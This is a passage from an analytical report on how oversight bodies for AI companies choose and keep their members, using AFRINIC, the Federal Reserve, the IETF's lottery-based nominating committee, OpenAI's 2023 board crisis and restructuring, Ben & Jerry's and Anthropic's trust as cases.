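A charter can end a founder's special powers on a set date, but someone then has to fill the founder's seat and, a few years later, the seats of everyone the founder appointed. There are four main ways to choose successors, and each has a typical weakness:

| Who chooses | Mainly protects against | How it tends to fail | A body that uses it |
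|---|---|---|---|
| The sitting members | Takeover by outsiders | Slow drift from the original purpose | US National Academy of Sciences |
| An outside body | Insiders who pick their friends | The appointer turns hostile or leaves seats empty | US Federal Reserve Board |
| A defined membership, by election | Leaders who ignore the people they serve | Low turnout, or false and bought votes | AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry |
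| A lottery | Deals over who gets a seat | Bad luck, or a pool packed by one side | The nominating committee of the Internet Engineering Task Force |

Many bodies mix these methods. At ARIN, AFRINIC's North American counterpart, members elect the board, but a nominating committee recruits candidates. According to ARIN's *Meet the 2026 Nomination Committee* (2026), the sitting trustees on that committee chose its newest community members. The board therefore has some influence over who runs for its seats.

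### When members elect the board

AFRINIC's board election of June 2025 failed because nobody could be sure whom the voters represented. ISPA (2025), a trade association of South African internet providers, reported that people arrived with more than 800 supposed powers of attorney, documents that let one person vote on another's behalf. These covered more than a third of AFRINIC's members, who number fewer than 2,400. One member's representative tried to vote and learned that a stranger had already done so in the member's name.

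The court-appointed receiver then running AFRINIC annulled the election within days, as Dabee (2025) told members in *Annulation of the 2025 Board Election Process*. For the new election, AFRINIC moved all voting online and refused proxies and powers of attorney, according to ITREALMS's *AFRINIC election annulled* (2025). The repeat election finished on 12 September, and the NRO (2025), the joint body of the world's address registries, welcomed the result.

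An AI overseer would find it harder to decide who its members should be. If the members are AI companies, they choose their own overseer. If anyone can join for a small fee, a company can pay for its supporters to join. Python avoids both problems because people earn a vote by working on the language, but few people outside an AI overseer's staff do comparable work for it.

### How long does a hostile appointer need?

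When an outside body fills the seats, whoever controls that body can eventually control the board. Staggered terms, which end at different times, slow this down.

If a board has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, one seat opens every *T*/*n* years. Suppose someone hostile to the board's purpose gains the power to fill seats, every member serves a full term, and nobody can reject the new appointees. The hostile appointer then needs between (*m* − 1) × *T*/*n* and *m* × *T*/*n* years to fill the *m* seats that make a majority, depending on how soon the first seat opens.

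| Board | Seats that open | Majority | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-year seats, all ending together | Five a year | 3 | Up to one year |
| Five staggered five-year seats | One a year | 3 | Two to three years |
| Federal Reserve Board: seven staggered 14-year seats | One every two years | 4 | Six to eight years |

The president nominates the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Senate confirms them. One new term begins on 1 February of each even-numbered year, while presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years. Scheduled openings therefore come about one, three, five and seven years into a presidency. They let a president fill two seats in a four-year term, and a majority only in the last year of a second term.

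In practice governors leave much sooner. Leubsdorf (2025) calculated in *Federal Reserve Board* that governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.9 years, with a median of 5.3. With seven seats, an average stay of 6.9 years produces about one vacancy a year, twice the scheduled rate. A president could then expect to fill a majority in roughly four years. The same could easily happen to an AI overseer, because companies may offer its members well-paid jobs long before their terms end.

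Members can also time their departures to influence who replaces them. Jerome Powell stayed on as a Fed governor after his term as chair ended in 2026, although recent chairs have usually left the board. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, reports that the president is trying to fire another governor, Lisa Cook, but that the Senate Democrats elected in November will probably block nominees they consider too close to him. Irwin suggests that Powell and two colleagues may now feel more comfortable leaving early. If so, they are relying more on the Senate's power to reject nominees than on the length of their own terms to protect the board.

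Vacancies can change who controls a board even if no one new is appointed. If four members of a seven-seat board leave, an appointer with two allies among the remaining three has a majority, unless a quorum rule stops the board from acting. The Federal Reserve Board has had as many as four vacancies at once. Going by Leubsdorf's dates, all its seats were filled only about 40 percent of the time between August 1979 and August 2025. Slow confirmations, frequent resignations, and disputes between presidents and the Senate explain some of this.

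To avoid empty seats, the charter could let members stay after their terms expire until their successors arrive, as Federal Reserve governors may. That doesn't help if a member resigns or dies, so the charter could also let a second body fill any seat that stays empty for more than, say, 90 days.

Founders usually appoint the first board all at once, so they also have to give its members terms of different lengths. When AFRINIC's members filled three seats on its governance committee in 2026, the candidate with the most votes got a term ending in 2029, the runner-up got one ending in 2028, and the third-placed candidate got one ending in 2027 (AFRINIC, 2026). To keep the terms staggered, anyone who replaces a member who leaves early should serve only the rest of that member's term, as at the Federal Reserve.

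A drawback of staggered terms is that a well-meaning appointer may need as long to win back a majority on a board like the Federal Reserve's as a hostile predecessor took to win it.

### How a board that picks itself can drift

A self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors, has no outside appointer who could use appointments to take it over. Anthropic's trustees use this method. The danger is that members compare each candidate with themselves, so a small change in the board affects every later choice.

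Suppose a board has five trustees, one of whom retires each year, and all five start with a score of 80 out of 100 for willingness to delay a dangerous AI model. Each year, the remaining four choose a likeable, well-qualified replacement who scores 5 points below their own average, perhaps because strict candidates are scarce. The first newcomer scores 75, and the second scores 73.75 because the first has already lowered the average. After ten years the board's average is 62 and still falling by about two points a year, even though no trustee has ever voted for a candidate who seemed far from the board's views at the time.

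*Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of process mathematically. Each member's opinion is a point on a line, and members vote for the candidate whose opinion is closer to their own. In a committee of fixed size, a member whose term has ended runs against a possible replacement. Under simple majority voting, repeated contests can move the committee arbitrarily far from where it started. Requiring even one vote more than a simple majority puts a limit on how far it can drift, and higher thresholds tighten that limit.

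These are worst-case results, because the model lets an adversary pick both the member up for replacement and the challenger. A higher voting threshold prevents drift only if the retiring member can stand again. In the five-trustee example, a strict trustee always leaves and every available candidate is a little weaker, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not stop the drift. Term limits, which many charters adopt to keep a board fresh, can therefore remove a protection against drift.

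If the choice must be unanimous, members may agree on almost nobody. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) analysed a growing club in which two candidates apply each round and one gets in only if every member prefers that person to the other. The expected size of the club grows as the eighth root of the number of rounds, so doubling it takes about 256 times as many rounds. A real board can negotiate, but it can still leave seats empty for a long time while looking for someone everyone likes.

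Alon and colleagues also found that a founder's veto may not preserve the founder's values. They placed a founder at one end of the line who could not control who applied but vetoed the more distant candidate in each pair. When admission also required the support of more than half the group, the group eventually admitted only people near the opposite end. If both candidates are far from the founder, nearly everyone prefers the closer one, who gets in. If both are near the founder, most members prefer the more distant one, whom the founder vetoes, so neither gets in.

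Published criteria help because they give the board a fixed standard. If the five trustees had to reject any candidate who scored below 75 for strictness, their average could never fall below 75. Nobody can measure strictness that exactly, but a charter can require things that outsiders can check, such as experience in safety testing and no financial ties to an AI company in the past three years.

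Selection criteria do little if the board knows only one sort of candidate, so it should also have to consider people nominated by outsiders. Universities, consumer groups and scientific societies could each suggest candidates, and the board could publish its reasons for turning down any it rejects.

Removal for cause is useful against a trustee who takes a bribe or stops attending meetings. It is a weak remedy for drift, because the colleagues who would have to vote for removal have probably drifted too. The power is more useful if people outside the board can start the process and decide the case.

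### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses a lottery to pick the committee that chooses its leaders. Each year a new nominating committee fills about half the seats on the steering group that manages standards work and on the board that looks after the internet's architecture, along with a few other posts. The 2026–27 committee has seven steering group seats to fill, six on the architecture board and one on the trust that holds the IETF's intellectual property, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*.

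The basic rules come from Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, and Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, updated the entry requirements. The process works like this:

1. People volunteer for the committee. They must have attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, or have served as chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years, or have written at least two IETF documents in the past five. Current members of the leadership bodies cannot volunteer.
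2. A lottery selects ten voting members, no more than two of whom may have the same main employer. The president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, appoints a chair who runs the process but doesn't vote on candidates.
3. The committee asks for nominations and comments, then chooses one candidate for each post. It cannot choose any of its own members.
4. A separate body confirms or rejects each candidate. The architecture board reviews candidates for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees review candidates for the architecture board. If they reject someone, the committee has to find another candidate.

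This lets some sitting leaders veto candidates for another leadership body, but not nominate their own. The committee also dissolves after about 15 months, so there is little point in spending years building influence over its members.

The rules for removing a leader keep the decision away from other leaders. Twenty people who qualify for the nominating committee can petition for a removal, as long as no more than two of them share an employer. The president of the Internet Society then appoints someone to chair a new committee, but must not judge the merits of the petition. The new committee's members, also chosen by lottery, investigate and can remove the leader with three-quarters of the votes cast.

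The most serious threat is that a company will pack the volunteer pool. Duke calculated that if there were 300 genuine volunteers, a company would need 365 of its own to have a better than even chance of getting six of the ten seats. If there were 168, the size of the whole pool in 2026, the company would need about 205 by the same formula.

The employer limit makes packing much harder. A group that wants six seats needs at least three organisations, and Duke's figure rises from 365 volunteers to 771. People could lie about where they work, but the IETF publishes volunteers' affiliations so that others can challenge them. Hundreds of unfamiliar names would also attract attention during the eight months or more it takes to attend three meetings. But attending online can be free, so an attacker no longer has to pay for hundreds of people to travel.

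### A lottery that anyone can check

The chair could still cheat by drawing names in private. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, solved this with public lottery results and a hash, the kind of fingerprint that an AI evaluator could use to prove that it had not swapped its test files. Suppose there are two places and five volunteers:

1. The chair publishes a numbered list: 1 Dara, 2 Eli, 3 Farah, 4 Goran, 5 Hana.
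2. The chair also publishes the formula and names a future draw of a public lottery.
3. After the draw, the chair puts the winning numbers in order and joins them into a string. Winning numbers of 31, 4 and 17 become "4.17.31./".
4. The chair adds a counter, set to zero, to both ends of the string and hashes the result. Real hashes are enormous numbers, but suppose this one is 4,738. Dividing by five leaves a remainder of 3. Remainders start at zero and the list starts at one, so the chair adds one and picks number 4, Goran.
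5. The chair crosses out Goran, sets the counter to one and hashes the string again. Suppose the result is 9,217. Dividing by the four remaining names leaves a remainder of 1, so the second of them, Eli, gets the other place.

Anyone can look up the winning numbers and repeat the calculation. The chair cannot arrange the list to favour a friend, because the chair publishes it before anyone knows the winning numbers.

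The list must not change afterwards. If the chair deleted Hana's name after finding her ineligible, the first division would be by four, with a remainder of 2. Farah would then replace Goran, even though the mistake had nothing to do with either of them. Eastlake advises leaving the list alone and skipping any ineligible person whose name comes up.

Eastlake rules out random sources that the IETF could influence, such as attendance at its own meetings, and warns against share prices, because a merger or trading suspension can make it unclear which figure to use. The last source to report should supply plenty of randomness by itself, because otherwise someone with a little influence over it could work out which result would suit them.

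Outsiders have already improved the process. In 2025, people on the IETF's mailing lists questioned the timing of the draws, and the chair moved all the draws to after the period for challenging the list of volunteers (Overeinder, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025).

In July 2026, the IETF used the winning numbers from four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, to select volunteers for its NomCom. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives all 26 numbers and the resulting hashes. The first hash, divided by 168, leaves a remainder of 20, so the first place went to number 21 on the list, Luis M. Contreras of Telefónica. Four of the first ten people drawn worked for Huawei companies. Because of the employer limit, the chair skipped two of them, and later a fifth Huawei employee, and moved on to the next people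 drawn.

### Do lotteries and outside appointers give up expertise?

Critics of lotteries can fairly object that people chosen by lot may lack the expertise the job requires. Outside appointers may not do much better, since they can reward loyalty instead of knowledge. American law requires the Federal Reserve's governors to come from different regions and at least one of them to have experience with community banks, but it doesn't require any of them to know much about monetary policy.

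The usual reply is to draw names from a pool of qualified people. Duke's entry rules require evidence of recent involvement, since volunteers need to understand how the IETF works. The IETF also uses the lottery only to choose a selection committee, which then looks for experts. Ten experienced participants can judge whether somebody would run the security work well, even if few of them could do it themselves. The leadership bodies tell the committee what expertise each post needs.

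Even if everyone in the pool is qualified, a lottery can give one faction a majority by chance. A faction that makes up 30 percent of a large pool has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least six seats on a committee of ten, and about a 22 percent chance of getting at least two on a panel of three. An AI overseer that uses a lottery should draw a fairly large committee and let a separate body reject the committee's choices.

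The bigger difficulty in AI is that many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. A limit of two members per employer works for the IETF because its participants come from many organisations. In AI, five large companies could fill all ten seats within that limit. An overseer would need a second limit, perhaps two out of ten, on the total number of members from the companies it oversees, and should count people who recently left those companies. It should also replace any member whose new job breaks either limit, which the IETF doesn't require.

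Such strict limits would shrink the pool, and Duke warns that overly narrow entry rules exclude useful people. Academics, government scientists, security researchers and staff of independent evaluators could fill many of the places, but some of them depend on AI companies for funding or access to models. The sitting overseers should not decide alone which of these ties matter, because anyone who can rewrite the entry rules has a large say in who wins the lottery.

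## What did OpenAI's crisis and restructuring show about legal control?

An overseer with secure seats and clear legal powers may still be unable to use those powers. OpenAI had a self-perpetuating board with full legal control and no obligation to make money for investors. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and co-founder. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

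### The board's powers in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. The directors soon decided that donations would not be enough, and in 2019 they moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). The directors' only duty was to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) that benefits all of humanity.

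OpenAI capped investors' profits and warned them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023, Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, but it had no say in who sat on the board.

### Five days in November

The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did.

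Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

On Sunday, the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

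By Wednesday the board had given in. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. They cite news reports that some directors thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly and too secretively. The board had learned about ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic.

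In March 2024, an independent review for the new board concluded instead that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the review, also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors have since testified in court that Altman misled them.

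These accounts are partly compatible, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them can't check whether the company is being careful. But how badly the directors failed depends on what they wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left. That is fair if their aim was safety. If they mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, they simply failed to get one. Some of the researchers might also have left anyway.

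### Why the legal power failed

Dismissing Altman took only four votes, and no court overturned the decision. The board failed because running OpenAI without him required a willing successor, hundreds of skilled employees and Microsoft's support. Most of these people accepted Altman's personal authority rather than the board's legal authority, to use Weber's distinction.

Microsoft's offer made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. Seven hundred people moving together could have carried on much the same work, since Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence, whereas an engineer who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing. The letter also let each employee see how many others were ready to go. This fits Buterin's view that people accept an authority partly because they expect others to. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI's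 staff could have come close to copying the company, as Steem's users had copied their ledger.

The 700 people who signed the letter may not all have thought Altman was right. Employees' financial stake in the subsidiary might have become worthless, and some may have signed because their colleagues had. But whatever their reasons, the board needed them to keep working.

The board might have won if it had secured a successor who would stay, gathered evidence to show the staff, and spoken to Microsoft in advance. It still kept some bargaining power, since Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. The episode shows that legal control can fail when an overseer lacks the support of the people it depends on.

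### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control and become a minority shareholder. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on a more conventional structure without a profit cap. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could object. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October.

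The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which let it appoint every director and remove any of them. The other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation chooses the replacements.

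Directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, under one of the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On all other questions, they can weigh the mission against profit.

### The power to halt a release

OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee six months after the crisis, with Altman as one of its four original members. At first the committee only made recommendations. Under the 2025 agreements, it belongs to the Foundation and can stop the release of a model, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

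Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone he designates, still decides for the company whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee disagrees, it has to overrule that decision. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters. But a September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's detailed powers, and OpenAI had not published it when critics asked for it in November 2025.

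A veto is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. In 2023, the directors needed hundreds of employees to keep working under a new chief executive, whereas halting a release mainly requires staff to hold a model back. Staff could still threaten to leave if the committee blocked a model they had worked on for a year. Fried and Reiter think this threat may deter the Foundation from slowing the company down. An attempt to stop a model that Altman wants to release would show whether the committee can use its veto.

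In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports his warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is some evidence that the Foundation will accept critics. However, he advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, and must stay out of the centre's model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI.

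### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them?

| Term | Who can enforce it | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all company directors | The Foundation, or the attorneys general if it neglects its duties | The Foundation's approval, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The Foundation, by replacing directors, or the attorneys general | The Foundation's approval of a change to the company's charter, and the attorneys general's agreement |
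| The committee can halt a release | The committee, or the attorneys general if it neglects its duties | A decision by the Foundation, with advance notice to California |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | The attorneys general | The attorneys general's agreement |

The 21 days' notice gives California's attorney general time to examine a proposal and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not give the state a veto. The Foundation's board could also give up its special shares, and the Foundation would then lose several of its powers.

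The greater weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and Christiano's arrival met that condition. But Bret Taylor still chairs both boards. If most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors provides little oversight.

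Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI staff and legal campaigners, makes this criticism but considers the outcome much better than the original proposal. It also points to a financial conflict, since the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years and so has a reason to favour speed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, although his reinstatement days later does little to show that the nonprofit had effective control.

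### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried a similar arrangement. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. Nine of its eleven members chose their own successors. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled money and operations.

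For about 20 years, the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board pushed through an announcement that Ben & Jerry's would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory and not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments.

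Unilever responded in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The board sued, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025, Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

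The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had publicly supported the 2021 decision, but they no longer controlled the company. Greenfield quit in 2025 during the dispute, and Cohen campaigned for the parent company to sell the brand to investors who shared its values.

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They think this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the only two companies they found where outside investors could not remove guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit. Critics of self-appointed guardians usually worry instead that the guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

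Two cases are limited evidence, and the harm to Unilever is hard to measure. Its share price fell in July 2021, but it had also published disappointing results that month. Fried and Reiter also argue that the Israel decision fell outside the brand's historical mission, which had focused on issues like farming and the environment. That is debatable, because the company's articles described the mission as "nonpartisan" but also included eliminating injustice in "international communities". Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

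*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues instead that a parent company with different motives and no effective check endangers a subsidiary's social mission. On either view, the board could make decisions but depended on Unilever to carry them out, much as OpenAI's directors had depended on their staff and Microsoft. The term limit also shows how an owner may be able to change the bylaws to remove guardians whose seats were supposed to be secure, though a court may yet reject that change.

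### Can a public enforcer replace founders' goodwill?

Ben & Jerry's directors had to defend their powers in court against the company that paid them, whereas OpenAI's structure has an outside enforcer. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

Private enforcement has worked poorly so far. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that a California jury rejected his claims in May 2026 after two hours because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form covered only the deadline, and Musk said he would appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a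 nonprofit's purpose. Filing deadlines are particularly hard to apply to mission drift, which has no obvious starting date. Musk also owns a competing AI business, so even a timely lawsuit would have raised doubts about his motives.

The attorneys general have a better record. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and pressure from two attorneys general helped preserve it. Neither depended on OpenAI for a job or needed the founders' goodwill. California's agreement with OpenAI also requires regular meetings with the state's attorney general and requires the Foundation to pay for outside experts to review major changes.

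But attorneys general are elected politicians, and their successors may have other priorities. They also have few staff for supervising charities. The Foundation must pay for experts on major transactions, but not for routine checks on whether the committee is doing its job. California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The agreement opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in the state, and its first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters there. A future attorney general might hesitate to block a profitable product if OpenAI threatened to move.

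California and OpenAI can also renegotiate their agreement. It lasts until both consent in writing to end it, so OpenAI can't end it alone. But the agreement doesn't require a judge's approval or a public hearing before they loosen its terms. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

That pressure may be growing. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to go public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August, its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also cut its target valuation for a private fundraising round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion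 because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That lower interest may have had nothing to do with the Foundation's powers, but future investors could still demand changes to them.

Having two states involved helps because OpenAI would have to persuade both attorneys general to relax the conditions they share. Founders of another oversight body could go further by putting such an agreement into a court order that only a judge can change, after public notice. They could also require the overseer to give the enforcer written reasons for each major decision. Without those reasons, the enforcer can't tell whether a committee that never blocks a release is satisfied with the releases or has stopped examining them.

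## What happens to control of Anthropic as its founders leave?

Anthropic has split control between two small groups. Outside trustees elect most of its directors, while seven founders share a controlling vote on most other matters that go to shareholders. If enough founders leave, that controlling vote ends and the trustees become the stronger group. The timing depends on whether successors can take the founders' places, and the trustees' power would then depend on whether anyone can still overrule them.

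### The trust Anthropic designed in 2023

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The design called for five trustees with no shares in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust runs the same risk of gradual drift as any self-perpetuating board.

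The trustees' power comes from Class T shares, which earn no money but let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, they would control more seats as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

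Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and left a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power.

The trust has an unusual problem with enforcement. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties, but this is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. The trust agreement therefore allows enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, the same parties the trust is meant to restrain. Anthropic also has no agreement comparable to the binding commitments OpenAI made to two attorneys general.

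Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Delaware law normally requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, this is about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, though people who are harmed by Anthropic's models and own no shares still cannot bring one.

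### Three years of vacancies

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who each ran a charity. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, both to avoid conflicts of interest with their other work. The trust then had three trustees instead of five for more than a year, until Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

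The trust appointed three more trustees in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Later that month, Lichtenberg counted four trustees, no longer including Cuéllar, and one empty seat. Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees left.

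The trust was also slow to fill its seats on Anthropic's board. It elected its first director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. In spring 2026 it had four of the seven directors, but Kreps resigned in May and his seat was still empty in early October. In the meantime, the trust had the right to a majority but had elected only three of the six remaining directors. Shareholders had elected the other three, and loops found that Anthropic's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, even though the trust was supposed to oversee him.

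The trustees could have ended this by appointing someone, since nobody else had to nominate or confirm a candidate. They may have wanted to find the right person before the company went public, but a rule letting another body fill any seat left vacant for 90 days would have given them a reason to hurry.

One-year terms also mean that a majority of the trustees can, within a year and without showing cause, get rid of a colleague they find too stubborn. A trustee who expects to need colleagues' votes every year may be less willing to disagree with them.

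### Who votes for what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. It covered 1.127 billion shares, most of them sold by the company and the rest by existing shareholders. The votes attached to those shares depend on a structure with five classes, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from three days earlier, describes:

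| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
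| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share and the public's Class A shares together elect the other three, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, hold two of those seats.

Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders. This is true of general shareholder votes, since all public shareholders together have only 49.9 percent, but not of board decisions. The founders have no vote on the trust's four directors, who can outvote the other three on board matters such as who should be chief executive.

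The trust's directors and the founders can each block a change to the company's charter, because Delaware law requires the board to approve it before shareholders vote. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Anyone who wants to weaken the trust without its consent therefore has to do so through the trust agreement.

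The listing also gave the founders some influence over nominations. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic is a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board, so the trust, which is a safeguard against the founders, also exempts the company from the safeguard of an independent nominating committee.

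### How the founders share one vote

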